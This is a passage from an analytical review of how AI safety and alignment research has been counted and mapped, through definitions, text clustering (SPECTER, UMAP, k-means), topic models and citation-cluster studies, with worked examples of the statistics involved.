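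### What broad and narrow definitions are good for

A broad count shows how much research aims to make AI systems work as intended without harming people, whether the systems run in hospitals, banks, cars or chatbots. A government writing standards for AI already in use would want this figure. ETO chose a broad definition to cover many plausible views of the field. With such a definition, analysts don't have to guess whether worry about advanced AI motivated a robustness paper. The broad definition also counts research on discrimination as safety research, which matters to people such as Silva and Oduro, who object to treating racial harm as a lesser concern.

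The drawback is that a total made up mostly of large topics barely changes when a small one grows. If 1% of ETO's safety articles were about loss of control, doubling that research would raise safety's share of AI research by only about 0.03 percentage points.

A narrow count better shows whether research on misalignment, misuse and loss of control is keeping pace with AI research as a whole. Donors who fund this research need that figure, and so does anyone checking whether companies' warnings about these risks have led to published research.

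Narrow definitions also differ. Silva and Oduro say their definition is narrower than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The company policies that Silva and Oduro's definition is based on differ from one another. NVIDIA's policy covers unlawful discrimination on a large scale, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. A definition modelled on those two policies would count some of the bias research that Silva and Oduro classify as ethics.

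Some people want an even narrower measure that counts only research likely to prevent a catastrophe. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 papers and used citations to expand the collection to almost 4,000. Its creator's impression, which he has not measured, is that most of them are not substantive, because academics are rewarded for novel, well-cited papers whether or not they reduce the danger. The Tracker's creators would like to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but they found that language models judge it poorly and that people's judgements can contradict each other.

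## Sorting alignment research into topics by its text

Most counts sort papers into topics chosen beforehand. Juric and colleagues fixed three subfields (technical safety, ethics and policy), and the Tracker's creators wrote out 17 topics for their model to choose from. In clustering, a program first groups texts by similarity, and researchers then work out what the texts in each group have in common. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) appears to have been the first study to cluster alignment research on a large scale.

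### The corpus

They collected about 53.5 million words, including blogs, books, newsletter summaries, wikis and transcripts of talks, but analyzed only 2,845 articles from the two largest sources that did not duplicate each other. Three-quarters of these (2,138) were posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site for alignment researchers, and the other 707 were arXiv preprints. They expected little bias from leaving out the rest, because authors tend to repost or announce blog posts and reports on the Forum.

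Kirchner and colleagues downloaded the posts in March 2022. For the arXiv papers, they started with Riedel and Deibel's hand-built database and added papers from two other bibliographies, a newsletter and their own reading.

They report that output rose from fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 to more than 400 by 2022. The Forum opened only in 2018, so some of this rise may come from researchers moving to a new venue. Most researchers had written fewer than five articles, while six had written more than 60. Forum posts usually had one author or a small team, but some arXiv papers had more than 60 authors. Part of that difference arose because some Forum users could not list co-authors until 2019.

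### Embedding, map and clusters

The analysis begins by turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that serve as coordinates, so that similar texts lie close together. Kirchner and colleagues used SPECTER, the model that ETO also used to find AI articles, to turn each title and abstract into 768 numbers. For the many forum posts without an abstract, they used the first two to five paragraphs instead.

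Cohan, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *SPECTER*, trained the model on about 684,000 sets of three scientific papers: a starting paper, a paper it cites and a paper it does not cite. For each set they calculated a penalty:

penalty = max(distance to cited paper − distance to uncited paper + 1, 0)

If the cited paper is at a distance of 3 and the uncited one at 3.4, the penalty is 0.6. Training adjusts the model to reduce these penalties, and the penalty for a set is zero once the uncited paper is at least 1 farther away than the cited one. For some sets, Cohan and colleagues made the task harder by choosing an uncited paper that is cited by one of the starting paper's references. Such papers are usually on a related subject, so the model has to learn finer distinctions. After training, the model needs only a paper's text, so it can place papers that nobody has cited yet.

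Kirchner and colleagues used UMAP, a technique introduced in *UMAP* (2018), to reduce the 768 dimensions to two so that they could plot the articles on a flat map. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) explains that UMAP first links each article to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links to closer ones. It then arranges the articles in two dimensions so that strongly linked ones end up near each other. Kirchner and colleagues set the number of neighbours at 250, almost 9% of their collection. Other settings gave similar maps, but the map became unstable below 40 neighbours.

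Any such map loses information. *A Process for Topic Modelling Via Word Embeddings* (2023) notes that dimension reduction does not necessarily preserve the original distances. Two groups that look far apart on the map may be closer together in the full space.

The clusters do not come from the map. Kirchner and colleagues applied k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to the full embedding and used the map only to display the result. K-means looks for k central points, called centres, that make this total as small as possible:

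SSE = Σₓ min_c ‖x − c‖²

Here x is an article's position, c is a centre, and ‖x − c‖ is the distance between them. SSE, the "sum of squared errors", is the sum over all articles of the squared distance to the nearest centre.

The algorithm starts with k centres, assigns every article to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its articles, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. Suppose four articles lie on a line at 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the two centres start at 1 and 2. The articles at 2, 9 and 10 go to the second centre, which moves to their average, 7. The article at 2 is now closer to the first centre and switches to it. The centres move to 1.5 and 9.5, where they stay, and the SSE has fallen to 1. With less clearly separated data, different starting points can lead to different final clusters. Kirchner and colleagues write that repeated runs on their data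 gave robust results.

### The five clusters

Kirchner and colleagues set k at 5 and obtained the following clusters:

| Label | Articles | Authors with the most articles |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | 567 | S. Levine (55), P. Abbeel (34), A. Dragan (29) |
| Alignment foundations | 988 | S. Armstrong (154), S. Garrabrant (95), A. Demski (94) |
| Tool alignment | 593 | J. Steinhardt (20), D. Hendrycks (17), E. Hubinger (14) |
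| AI governance | 383 | D. Kokotajlo (21), A. Dafoe (19), G. Worley III (11) |
| Value alignment | 670 | S. Armstrong (54), S. Byrnes (32), P. Christiano (29) |

The agent alignment cluster covers systems that act in an environment and are usually trained by reinforcement learning. Tool alignment covers systems that turn an input into an output, and the main example in 2022 was the large language model. Alignment foundations covers attempts to formalize the field's basic concepts. Value alignment covers ways to learn what people want and keep AI systems from acting against it. Governance covers how society should handle the arrival of advanced AI.

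The sizes add up to 3,201, which is 356 more than the number of articles in the two sources. Kirchner and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the sizes are best treated as approximate.

They found that articles on foundations, values and governance tended to appear on the Forum, while articles on agents and tools tended to appear on arXiv. The tendency toward arXiv cannot be very strong if the reported paper counts are right. The agent and tool clusters have 1,160 articles between them, so even if they contained all 707 arXiv papers, 39% of their articles would be forum posts. That share would be lower if the unexplained 356 articles also came from arXiv.

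To measure how unequally researchers contributed to each cluster, Kirchner and colleagues calculated the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality:

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n² × average)

Each x is the number of articles by one of the n researchers. The coefficient is 0 if everyone has written the same number and approaches 1 if one person has written nearly everything. Four researchers with 1, 1, 1 and 5 articles have a Gini coefficient of 24 ÷ 64, or 0.375.

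Authorship was most concentrated in the alignment foundations cluster, where the five most prolific authors wrote 444 articles, at most 45% of the total. In tool alignment, the top five wrote 75, at most 13%. Both percentages would be lower if some of these authors wrote together. Stuart Armstrong is among the top five in every cluster except tool alignment. Some of this concentration arises because a researcher can write many forum posts in the time it takes to finish one paper, so it does not show that a few people did most of the work on foundations.

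### The missing arXiv papers

In the original data, the number of arXiv papers dropped sharply after 2019, while forum posts kept increasing. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their collection method had caused the drop, because the database they started from dated from 2020 and they had added newer papers by hand. Riedel and Deibel had also found fewer technical papers for 2020, so a real dip that year is possible, but it would not explain a lasting decline.

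To find the missing papers, Kirchner and colleagues trained a classifier on the SPECTER embeddings. The positive examples were the 707 alignment papers, and the negative examples were 1,679 arXiv papers that the 707 cite but that were not in the collection. Like ETO, they used logistic regression. Their classifier gave each paper a score from 0% to 100%. They trained it on 80% of the papers and tested it on the rest.

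The classifier had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.75 on the test papers, which means it scores a randomly chosen alignment paper higher than a randomly chosen cited paper 75% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. The test included only about 480 papers, so chance alone could move the figure by about 0.05 either way.

Kirchner and colleagues then scored every paper in cs.AI, arXiv's section for artificial intelligence. They counted papers scoring above 75% as alignment research, a cut-off they chose by looking at individual papers and at the scores of forum posts. This gave 4,621 papers, more than six times the hand-made collection. In this larger set, the number of arXiv papers a year rose as fast as the number of forum posts.

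An AUC of 0.75 is modest, but it doesn't directly show how many of the 4,621 papers are false positives, because it measures how well the classifier ranks papers across all cut-offs rather than its precision at one of them. Alignment papers made up 30% of the training examples but must be far rarer in cs.AI, which tends to lower precision.

If 2% of cs.AI papers were on alignment, a paper right at the 75% cut-off would have only roughly a 13% chance of being alignment research. The training data had 707 alignment papers and 1,679 others, or odds of about 0.42 to 1. A score of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, so the paper's text has raised the odds about sevenfold. For cs.AI papers, the odds would start at 1 to 49, and a sevenfold increase would bring them to 1 to 7. Papers with higher scores would be more likely to be alignment research. The calculation also assumes that other cs.AI papers resemble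 the cited papers, when most are probably easier to reject. The classifier did reliably reject 1,000 quantum physics papers, but these are much easier to tell apart from alignment research than other AI papers are.

The bigger problem is that classification errors could distort the growth curve. If the classifier wrongly accepts a constant percentage of cs.AI papers, false positives increase as the section grows, and some of the apparent growth in alignment research is really growth in AI research. Other errors would make the growth look smaller than it was. Most of the positive examples were from 2019 or earlier, so the classifier may have missed recent papers on new topics. Some negative examples were probably alignment papers missing from the collection, which would have trained the classifier to reject similar papers.

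Kirchner and colleagues did not report how many of a random sample of the 4,621 papers were actually about alignment. Without that check, their correction is good evidence that the number of alignment papers on arXiv did not decline after 2019, but it provides little evidence of how fast the number grew.

### Testing the clusters

K-means always returns the number of clusters the user specifies, even when the data have no groups. Kirchner and colleagues chose this number, k, using the elbow method. They plotted the sum of squared errors (SSE) for different values of k and looked for the bend where adding more clusters stops reducing the error much. They acknowledge that the choice is partly subjective.

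The elbow method is unreliable, according to Schubert's *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (2022). He found that evenly scattered points with no clusters produce nearly the same curve as points in three clear groups, and that stretching an axis can create or remove a bend in the curve. All the formulas he tested for finding the elbow automatically failed on artificial data with 25 groups.

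One alternative is the variance ratio criterion, which compares the spread between clusters with the spread inside them:

VRC = [(SSE₁ − SSEₖ) ÷ (k − 1)] ÷ [SSEₖ ÷ (n − k)]

SSE₁ is the error with a single cluster and n is the number of articles. The best k has the highest score. In Schubert's test, this criterion found all 25 groups, but it still divided the evenly scattered points unless someone inspected the scores. The silhouette, another popular measure, gave 21 because it merged groups that touched. Alignment topics surely overlap too, so different criteria might give different numbers of clusters.

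Kirchner and colleagues labeled the clusters themselves after looking at who wrote the most in each, then checked the labels against each cluster's most frequent words. The labels fit those words, but other names would too. In the word clouds at the end of the paper, the first three clusters have the narrower names "reinforcement learning", "agent foundations" and "language modeling". A reader who saw only the label "tool alignment" might expect work on safe tools, but that cluster's frequent words include "dataset", "accuracy" and "benchmark".

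SPECTER learned from citations which kinds of text belong together, so its embedding is not based purely on the words. If groups found through citations matched these five clusters, the match would therefore be weaker evidence than one between two independent methods. But the training papers came from science in general, and few can have been about alignment, so the clusters do not simply reproduce alignment researchers' own citations.

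The mix of sources is probably a more serious problem. Cohan and colleagues trained SPECTER on the titles and abstracts of scientific papers, which are written very differently from the opening paragraphs of a forum post. Articles from the two sources tended to occupy different parts of the map, although the boundary was gradual. The clusters may therefore reflect writing style as well as topic, which would help explain why three lean towards the Forum and two towards arXiv. A simple test would be to cluster the posts and papers separately. If both produced similar topics, style would be a less likely explanation.

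Kirchner and colleagues checked whether the clusters persisted after they added the new arXiv papers. They redrew the UMAP map with the larger collection, coloured the original articles by their old clusters and found that the colours still formed distinct regions. This shows that the map changed little, but they didn't rerun k-means, so it doesn't show that the algorithm would find the same five clusters in the larger collection.

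A proper stability check would repeat the clustering itself. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes a popular way of using such checks to choose k, the number of clusters, by picking the value that gives the most stable results. For the alignment corpus, researchers could draw many random samples of, say, 80% of the articles, cluster each one, and measure how often two articles that share a cluster in one sample also share one in another. They would repeat this for each k from 2 to perhaps 20.

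*Simultaneous Estimation of Number of Clusters and Feature Sparsity* (2019) describes a related measure, prediction strength. Researchers divide the articles into two halves and cluster each half. They then assign the articles in the second half to the centres found in the first, and check whether articles from the same cluster stay together. If a cluster of 100 articles splits evenly between two of the first half's centres, only about half of its pairs stay together, which suggests that the cluster is not a natural group. A high score wouldn't prove that the clusters are topics, because a division between forum posts and papers could also score highly.

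### A topic model of language-processing papers

Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, also grouped alignment research by its text, but combined software with reading by hand. They wanted to know what researchers mean by socially desirable behaviour in an AI system. They used papers from 2022 to August 2025 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research.

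Dönmez and Falenska began with 1,089 papers that matched at least two of seven keywords, such as "align", "moral" and "prefer". A program sorted these into 20 clusters and a residual group, and they removed the clusters that were clearly about something else, such as medicine or code generation. Three annotators then read the titles and abstracts of the remaining 790 papers and judged that 497 were about alignment. Of these, 206 were purely technical and 291 also addressed social questions. The balance between the two depends partly on the keywords, because "moral" and "value" are more likely to match papers on social questions.

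The first clustering was fragile because its UMAP reduction used only 2 neighbours, compared with Kirchner and colleagues' 250. It also left 285 papers, about a quarter, in the residual group. Kirchner and colleagues used k-means, which has no residual group, so every article went into one of their five clusters, however poorly it fitted. Clustering errors matter less for Dönmez and Falenska, because they used the clusters only to discard irrelevant papers and then read the rest.

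The final topic model covers 281 papers, the 291 on social questions minus 10 that involved images or other media. It uses non-negative matrix factorization. The program makes a table with a row for each abstract and a column for each word or two-word phrase, with more weight for terms that are frequent in that abstract but rare in the others. It then approximates this table (X) as the product of two smaller ones:

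X ≈ W × H

W gives the strength of each topic in each abstract, and H gives the weight of each term in each topic. No entry can be negative, so every abstract is a sum of topics. The researchers assign each paper to its strongest topic. As with k-means, they have to choose the number of topics, and they chose ten.

The annotators had also labelled the behaviour that each paper tried to align, such as safety or fairness. Setting each topic beside the closest of these labels shows how much the method matters:

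| Topic found by the model | Papers | Closest hand label | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, veracity and stereotypes | 45 | Bias and fairness | 19 |
| Learning from human feedback | 39 | none | |
| Preference data and response ranking | 36 | none | |
| Jailbreaks, red-teaming and safety | 32 | Safety | 62 |
| Theories and datasets of values | 28 | Values | 15 |
| Personalization | 25 | Personalization | 31 |
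| Moral beliefs | 22 | Morals and ethics | 26 |
| Multilingual training | 21 | Language | 10 |
| Factual accuracy and consistency | 17 | Factual accuracy | 22 |
| Culture | 16 | Culture | 33 |

The annotators found almost twice as many safety papers as the model. A paper that uses human feedback to make a chatbot safer can share most of its vocabulary with other papers on feedback, so the model may group it with them, while an annotator would label it as safety because of its goal. The annotators could also give a paper several labels. Their most common label was "underspecified", which they gave to 69 papers whose abstracts did not make clear what was being aligned. The model still assigned these papers to topics.

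The hand labels are also uncertain. On a first batch of 50 papers, the annotators' average agreement on whether a paper was about alignment was only 0.55 (Cohen's kappa). It rose to 0.80 on a second batch, after they discussed their disagreements. They then divided the remaining papers among themselves, so agreement on those papers could not be measured.

### A classification made by hand

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts a year of papers and posts into about 70 research agendas, grouped in a tree. An agenda may be a shared method, a shared aim or a set of people who work together. The review covers only technical work, not policy or misuse. The team spent about two hours on each entry.

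According to its *Methodology* page, the team collected over 3,000 links and had a language model filter them and suggest an agenda for each. The model systematically missed relevant work, so the team went through the filtered links again by hand. They also asked AI to revise the tree to fit the papers and tried automated clustering, but did not think either worked well. An item can appear under several agendas, which k-means does not allow.

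The tree also depends on judgement. The team's main division was between "control" and "understanding" in 2024, but in 2025 it switched to "black-box" work, which deals with a model from the outside, and "white-box" work, which examines its internal parts. An earlier edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, began with understanding existing models and controlling them, and its compilers called even a list of links "plenty subjective". A branch may therefore grow or shrink between editions because the tree was reorganised.

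Hand checking missed some errors. A commenter whose organisation appears in the 2025 review reported that three of the organisation's listed outputs had working links but invented titles, and that a listed critique did not seem to exist. The commenter suspected that a language model was responsible. The team told another reader that they had written the review themselves.

### Which divisions recur

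| Subject | Kirchner and colleagues | Dönmez and Falenska | Arb Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human values and preferences | one cluster | at least four topics | spread over many agendas |
| Theory and foundations | largest cluster | no topic | one branch |
| Interpretability | no cluster | no topic | one of the largest branches |
| Attacks and safeguards | no cluster | one topic | several agendas |
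| Governance | one cluster | no topic | outside the scope |
| Agents separate from language models | yes | no | no |

Work on human values and preferences appears in all three schemes. Arb Research's scheme has no single branch for it, but Arb also matched its agendas to a list of basic alignment problems, linking 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 to the problem of building systems that accept correction. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, another hand-made scheme, begins with value learning. The topic seems to be more than a product of one algorithm, though Dönmez and Falenska's keywords made it almost certain to appear in their data.

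Theory forms its own group in the two schemes that include forum posts, but its share differs widely between them. The foundations cluster held 31% of Kirchner and colleagues' articles, while the theory branch holds 65 of the roughly 770 outputs listed under Arb Research's agendas, or about 8%. Theory's share of the field has probably shrunk by less than these figures suggest, because Kirchner and colleagues counted every Forum post up to March 2022 except event notices, whereas Arb Research selected notable work from a single year.

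A clustering with few groups can hide a large topic. The 2022 study has no interpretability cluster, although interpretability is the largest topic in both conference counts and Arb Research lists about 200 outputs under white-box safety. With k set at 5, a topic needs a large share of the articles or a very distinctive vocabulary to get its own cluster. Interpretability papers probably went mostly into the tool alignment cluster, and a larger k might have separated them.

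The division between agents and tools has held up the worst. In 2022, research on agents was mostly about reinforcement learning in games and robots, and language models were the standard example of a system that did not act. Developers have since built agents out of language models, so a single paper could now belong in both clusters.

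## Groups of safety papers found through citations

Kirchner and colleagues grouped alignment articles by their wording, while other researchers have grouped papers by their references. A citation cluster is a group of papers with closer citation links to each other than to other papers. The Map of Science, which ETO's parent centre CSET first released in 2021, divides the world's research into such clusters, and researchers have used it to look for safety research.

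### How a citation cluster forms

A program treats each paper as a point and each citation as a link between two points. It then looks for a way of dividing the papers that leaves many links inside the groups and few between them. The usual score for a division is its modularity:

modularity = Σ [L ÷ m − (d ÷ 2m)²]

The sum runs over all clusters. L is the number of links inside a cluster, m is the number of links in the whole network, and d is the sum of the link counts of the papers in the cluster, so a link inside the cluster counts twice. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the cluster, and the second is the share expected by chance.

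Suppose twelve papers form two groups of six, with 10 links inside each group and 2 between them. Treating the groups as separate clusters gives a modularity of 2 × [10 ÷ 22 − (22 ÷ 44)²], or about 0.41. Putting all twelve papers in one cluster gives 0.

ETO uses the Leiden algorithm to search for divisions with high modularity. Because the search involves chance, ETO runs it five times and discards any link whose two papers shared a cluster in fewer than three runs. After a final run, it breaks up clusters with fewer than 50 articles and moves each article to the remaining cluster it is most strongly connected to. ETO adds articles less than 1,000 days old only after the clusters have formed, so a new topic cannot get its own cluster until almost three years after its first papers appear.

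Grouping papers by citations can give different results from grouping them by wording. Two papers on reward hacking may use the same terms without their authors knowing of each other's work, while a paper on fooling speech recognition may cite one on fooling image classifiers but share few technical terms with it. ETO points out that citations can also reflect a common language or professional ties, so a cluster does not always have a single topic. Since December 2025, ETO has grouped papers by both citations and the similarity of their titles and abstracts.

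### Eight clusters in the Map of Science

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used an earlier version of the Map based on citations alone. They looked for clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what its goal should be instead of receiving a fixed one. They worked in four steps:

1. They drew up keywords for the three areas, such as "adversarial example", "explainability" and "inverse reinforcement learning". They left out terms that are common throughout machine learning, such as "distributional shift".
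2. They selected clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least 50% were AI papers. This gave 42 clusters.
3. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and dropped those about other subjects, such as spelling correction and electronic health records. This left 13.
4. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each remaining cluster, large enough to estimate the share of relevant papers to within ten percentage points. They kept clusters with an estimate of at least 40%.

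Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers:

| Area | Main content | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples and tampering with training data | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verification | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making machine learning models easier to understand | 3,521 | 86% |
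| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots learning from people and working with them | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring goals from behaviour or feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | Ways for people to train robots | 435 | 62% or 59% |

The last two clusters have two estimates because the main text and the appendix give different figures. Either way, the eight clusters contain between 12,000 and 13,000 relevant papers. The largest cluster, which is almost entirely about adversarial examples, accounts for 72% of the papers in the robustness group.

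The robustness clusters contain almost no papers from before 2014. Their output began to grow around 2015 and accelerated around 2017. Interpretability also grew rapidly in the second half of the decade. Reward learning output was steadier from the early 2010s and grew less sharply, which Toner and Acharya think may reflect steadier interest in robotics than in deep learning.

The United States produced the most papers in all three areas. China's output on robustness grew rapidly between 2018 and 2020, but China was far behind in interpretability, where the European Union was a close second. Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's data protection law may have encouraged interpretability work, because people expected the law to give them a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they did not test this. The EU was also second in reward learning, with China third.

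### What a threshold leaves out

The 40% rule made little difference to the result. The five shortlisted clusters that Toner and Acharya rejected were at most 28% relevant and together contained only about 530 relevant papers. The eight they kept were all estimated to be at least 56% relevant, so any threshold from 30% to 55% would have selected the same clusters.

The requirement that 5% of a cluster's papers contain a keyword probably excluded more. Suppose two topics have 1,000 papers each. If 800 papers on the first topic are in one cluster of 1,000, that cluster qualifies. If the papers on the second topic are spread evenly over 50 clusters of 1,000, they make up 2% of each, and none of those clusters qualifies. The method would report 1,000 papers for the first topic, including 200 irrelevant ones, and none for the second.

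Many safety papers could be missing for this reason. Toner and Acharya found over 1.9 million papers in clusters that were mostly about AI. If 1% of those outside their eight clusters were relevant, that would be nearly 19,000 papers, more than they found inside the eight clusters. They acknowledge that some work on reward learning probably belongs to general clusters on reinforcement learning.

Their estimate that safety may make up less than 1% of AI research (15,197 ÷ 1.9 million, or 0.8%) is therefore probably too low for the three areas they studied. ETO's classifier labels papers individually, so it can find safety research in any cluster. ETO used it to estimate that safety made up 2% of AI research in 2017–2022, though part of the difference comes from ETO's broader definition of safety and the later years it covered.

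Toney and Probasco found further signs that some topics are more scattered than others in *Who Cares About Trust?* (2023). They searched AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 terms connected with trustworthy AI, such as "safety", "privacy" and "fairness", and found 322,209 papers. They kept the clusters in which at least 25% of the papers contained one of the terms, which left 18 clusters.

AI papers containing "safety" appeared in 9,120 clusters, those containing "robustness" in 8,758, and those containing "fairness" in only 958. Fairness was a much rarer term, but it was the leading one in one of the 18 clusters. Toney and Probasco conclude that safety and robustness are concerns throughout AI research, while fairness is a more distinct specialty. The counts exaggerate the contrast, since a more common word will usually appear in more clusters even if its papers are no more scattered.

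According to ETO's *Who cares about trust?*, a blog post on the same study, the 18 clusters contained 29,858 articles from the latest five years. Most of the 322,209 keyword papers must therefore fall outside these clusters, though many of them use a word such as "safety" in an unrelated sense, as in work on detecting whether cyclists wear helmets.

The densest clusters seem to show up even when the method changes. CSET rebuilt the Map in August 2021, so the eight clusters no longer exist in their original form, but Toner and Acharya list the closest match for each. Four of these matches, three on robustness and one on interpretability, are among the five clusters that Toney and Probasco single out for consistently high keyword shares. The two studies' keywords overlap, especially for interpretability, so their agreement is only a partial check.

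Vocabulary can also change a lot within one line of research. In Toney and Probasco's cluster on adversarial attacks, the share of papers containing one of their terms rose from 25% to 57% from about 2017 onwards. A keyword count would have grown 2.3 times as much as the cluster itself. This fits the earlier signs that authors have adopted safety terms for familiar work, though some of the rise may reflect a real change in what the papers were about.

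### The clusters ETO highlighted

In 2024, ETO searched the Map for large, fast-growing clusters of safety research and highlighted clusters on data poisoning (tampering with training data so that a model learns the wrong thing), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias, and detecting inputs unlike a model's training data. All five are safety topics in the broad sense, but most work on fairness and gender bias falls outside the narrow sense.

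The Map's current rule for selecting safety clusters is much looser than the one Toner and Acharya used. ETO includes a cluster if its classifier labels at least 10% of the cluster's articles from the last five years as safety research. This rule finds safety topics that are mixed with other work, but it can also select clusters that contain no safety research. As calculated earlier, the classifier wrongly labelled about 13% of the non-safety articles in its validation set, so a cluster of similar articles could pass the 10% threshold.

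ETO's *Red-hot topics in AI research*, written when the clusters were still based on citations alone, applied stricter size and growth criteria to the whole Map. Only 39 of nearly 86,000 clusters had at least 2,000 articles from the previous five years and a growth rating in the top tenth. Of these, 21 were about AI, including clusters on gender bias in language models, the manipulation of facial recognition systems, and models that leak their training data.

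ETO does not seem to have published a newer list for safety as a whole, and its 2025 update of the safety figures names no clusters. The nearest equivalent is its *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity*, which uses cluster titles introduced in April 2026. Of 84 clusters relevant to both AI and cybersecurity, eight had at least 1,000 articles from the last five years and a growth rating of 90 or higher. The fastest-growing, "Security and Safety of Language Models", grew faster than 99.97% of all clusters in the Map. The largest, with 5,020 articles, was about privacy and security in federated learning, which trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place.

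These lists do not show that researchers' interest has moved from fairness to the security of language models. The newest search was limited to cybersecurity, so a cluster on fairness had little chance of appearing. The Map also does not record how a cluster developed. ETO last rebuilt the clusters in 2025, so papers published after about March 2023 were not used to form them. The language-model cluster must have formed around older work and then gained the many papers that followed.

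### Four years of the FAccT conference

Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, started from one conference instead of a map of all science. FAccT, the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, is a leading venue for AI ethics research. They collected 224 of its papers and extended abstracts from 2018 to 2021, then added every paper that cited one of these or appeared in its references. They divided this network into communities with the Louvain algorithm, which also optimizes modularity. They repeated the analysis with a second database because both databases had gaps in their citation data.

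They named the communities after reading the titles of the papers in them. The ten largest were:

- social science, ethics and accountability
- fairness and machine learning
- explainability
- bias in the word embeddings used in language software
- bias in computer vision
- privacy and security
- recommender systems
- sponsored search and news media
- racial disparities
- strategic responses, such as people changing their behaviour to influence an algorithm's decision

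One of the largest communities covered both fairness and machine learning. Laufer and colleagues take the lack of separate communities for the two topics as a sign that research at the conference concentrates on making machine learning fair, although the conference's stated aims cover technology in society more generally. The explainability community was about as large but had weaker links to the others.

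They also grouped the full-length FAccT papers by their wording, using a topic model with 22 topics. Four of these were about fairness, including one with words such as "parity" and "protected" and another with "optimal" and "cost". The citation network had one main community for fairness in machine learning, with separate communities for bias in language software and in computer vision. The topic model therefore divided fairness research by how papers wrote about it, while the citation network divided it by technical field. The comparison is rough because the topic model covered only FAccT papers and the network also included their neighbours. One of the 22 topics consisted mostly of words such as "may", "should" and "possibly", which reflect style rather than subject.

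The methods gave consistent results on the conference's main subject. Laufer and colleagues also labelled the papers by hand and found that 69% dealt with fairness, 26% with transparency and 26% with accountability. The topic model showed that legal, social science and ethics papers became more common over the four years, and the network had a large community for such work.

None of the ten communities is about misalignment or loss of control. This is weak evidence that ethics and safety were separate, because the network includes only papers one citation away from a FAccT paper. The network would leave out any group of safety papers without such a link.

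### One field or several

Toner and Acharya's clusters suggest that safety research in the broad sense was several literatures in the years up to 2020. The most cited papers differed by area. In robustness, they were two early papers on adversarial examples, from 2014 and 2015. In interpretability, a 2014 paper on visualising the inner workings of image classifiers had more than twice as many citations as any other. In reward learning, the most cited were a 2009 survey of robots learning from demonstrations and two papers from 2000 and 2004 on inferring goals from behaviour. Toner and Acharya found robustness the most cohesive area. They thought reward learning fitted the safety label least well, because much of it aimed to make robots more responsive to individual users.

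Writing about AI risk formed another cluster of 1,268 papers, of which an estimated 41% were relevant to safety. It was not one of the eight because fewer than half of its papers were about AI. The most cited work in it was Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, a popular book from 2005, followed by *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. That paper was meant to turn philosophical worries into technical problems for machine learning researchers, but its citation links placed it among works of philosophy and futurism.

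The number of clusters alone is weak evidence of how divided the field is. Toner and Acharya counted nearly 2,000 clusters for AI as a whole, so any large topic would probably occupy several. The number also depends on the data and the method. The Map had more than 120,000 clusters in 2023 and has about 92,000 now. A better test would be whether safety clusters cite each other more than they cite neighbouring work on robotics or computer vision, but Toner and Acharya do not report this.

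The cluster on the security and safety of language models could mean that some of these literatures are now merging. But ETO now also groups papers by the wording of their titles and abstracts, so papers that share terms such as "language model" and "safety" can end up in the same cluster even if they rarely cite each other.

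## Citations between safety research and mainstream machine learning

Critics often assume that AI safety research is insular. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world and may have lost some benefits of academic research as a result. Counting citations in both directions between safety research and mainstream machine learning would test this, but nobody appears to have done so for safety research as a whole. The Tracker's creators list citation flow as future work. The available evidence comes from a few topics close to safety and from average citation counts.

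### How to measure isolation

Citation flow is the number of references that papers in one field make to papers in another. Raw flows mostly reflect size, because a field with more papers offers more to cite. *Quantifying the higher-order influence of scientific publications* (2020) reports a correlation above 0.9 between the citation flows of disciplines and the number of articles in them. Researchers therefore compare each flow with what the sizes of the fields would predict:

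ratio = share of field A's references that go to field B ÷ field B's share of all citable papers

A ratio of 1 means that papers in field A cite field B as often as they would if they picked papers at random. Suppose safety makes up 3% of the citable papers in machine learning. Safety papers send 30% of their references to other safety papers, and all other papers send 1% of theirs to safety papers. The full table is:

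| References from | To safety papers | To other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 30% ÷ 3% = 10 | 70% ÷ 97% = 0.72 |
| Other papers | 1% ÷ 3% = 0.33 | 99% ÷ 97% = 1.02 |

In this example, safety papers cite each other ten times as often as expected. Most of their references are still to mainstream papers, which they cite at 0.72 times the expected rate. Mainstream papers cite safety papers at only a third of the expected rate, so mainstream researchers neglect safety research more than the reverse.

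The two directions can differ because each row describes the choices of a different group of authors, so a single number for "isolation" would hide the difference. If 3% of the references in other papers were to safety research, their ratio would be 1 and safety research would have its fair share of mainstream readers, even if safety papers cited each other heavily.

The share of citations that stay within safety research depends on whether one counts references made or citations received. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 papers, 300 of them on safety, and each paper makes 40 references, all to papers in the corpus. The safety papers make 12,000 references, 3,600 of them to safety papers. The other 9,700 papers make 388,000 references, 3,880 of them to safety papers. Safety papers therefore make 30% of their references to other safety papers, but receive 48% of their citations from them.

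### Ways the ratio can mislead

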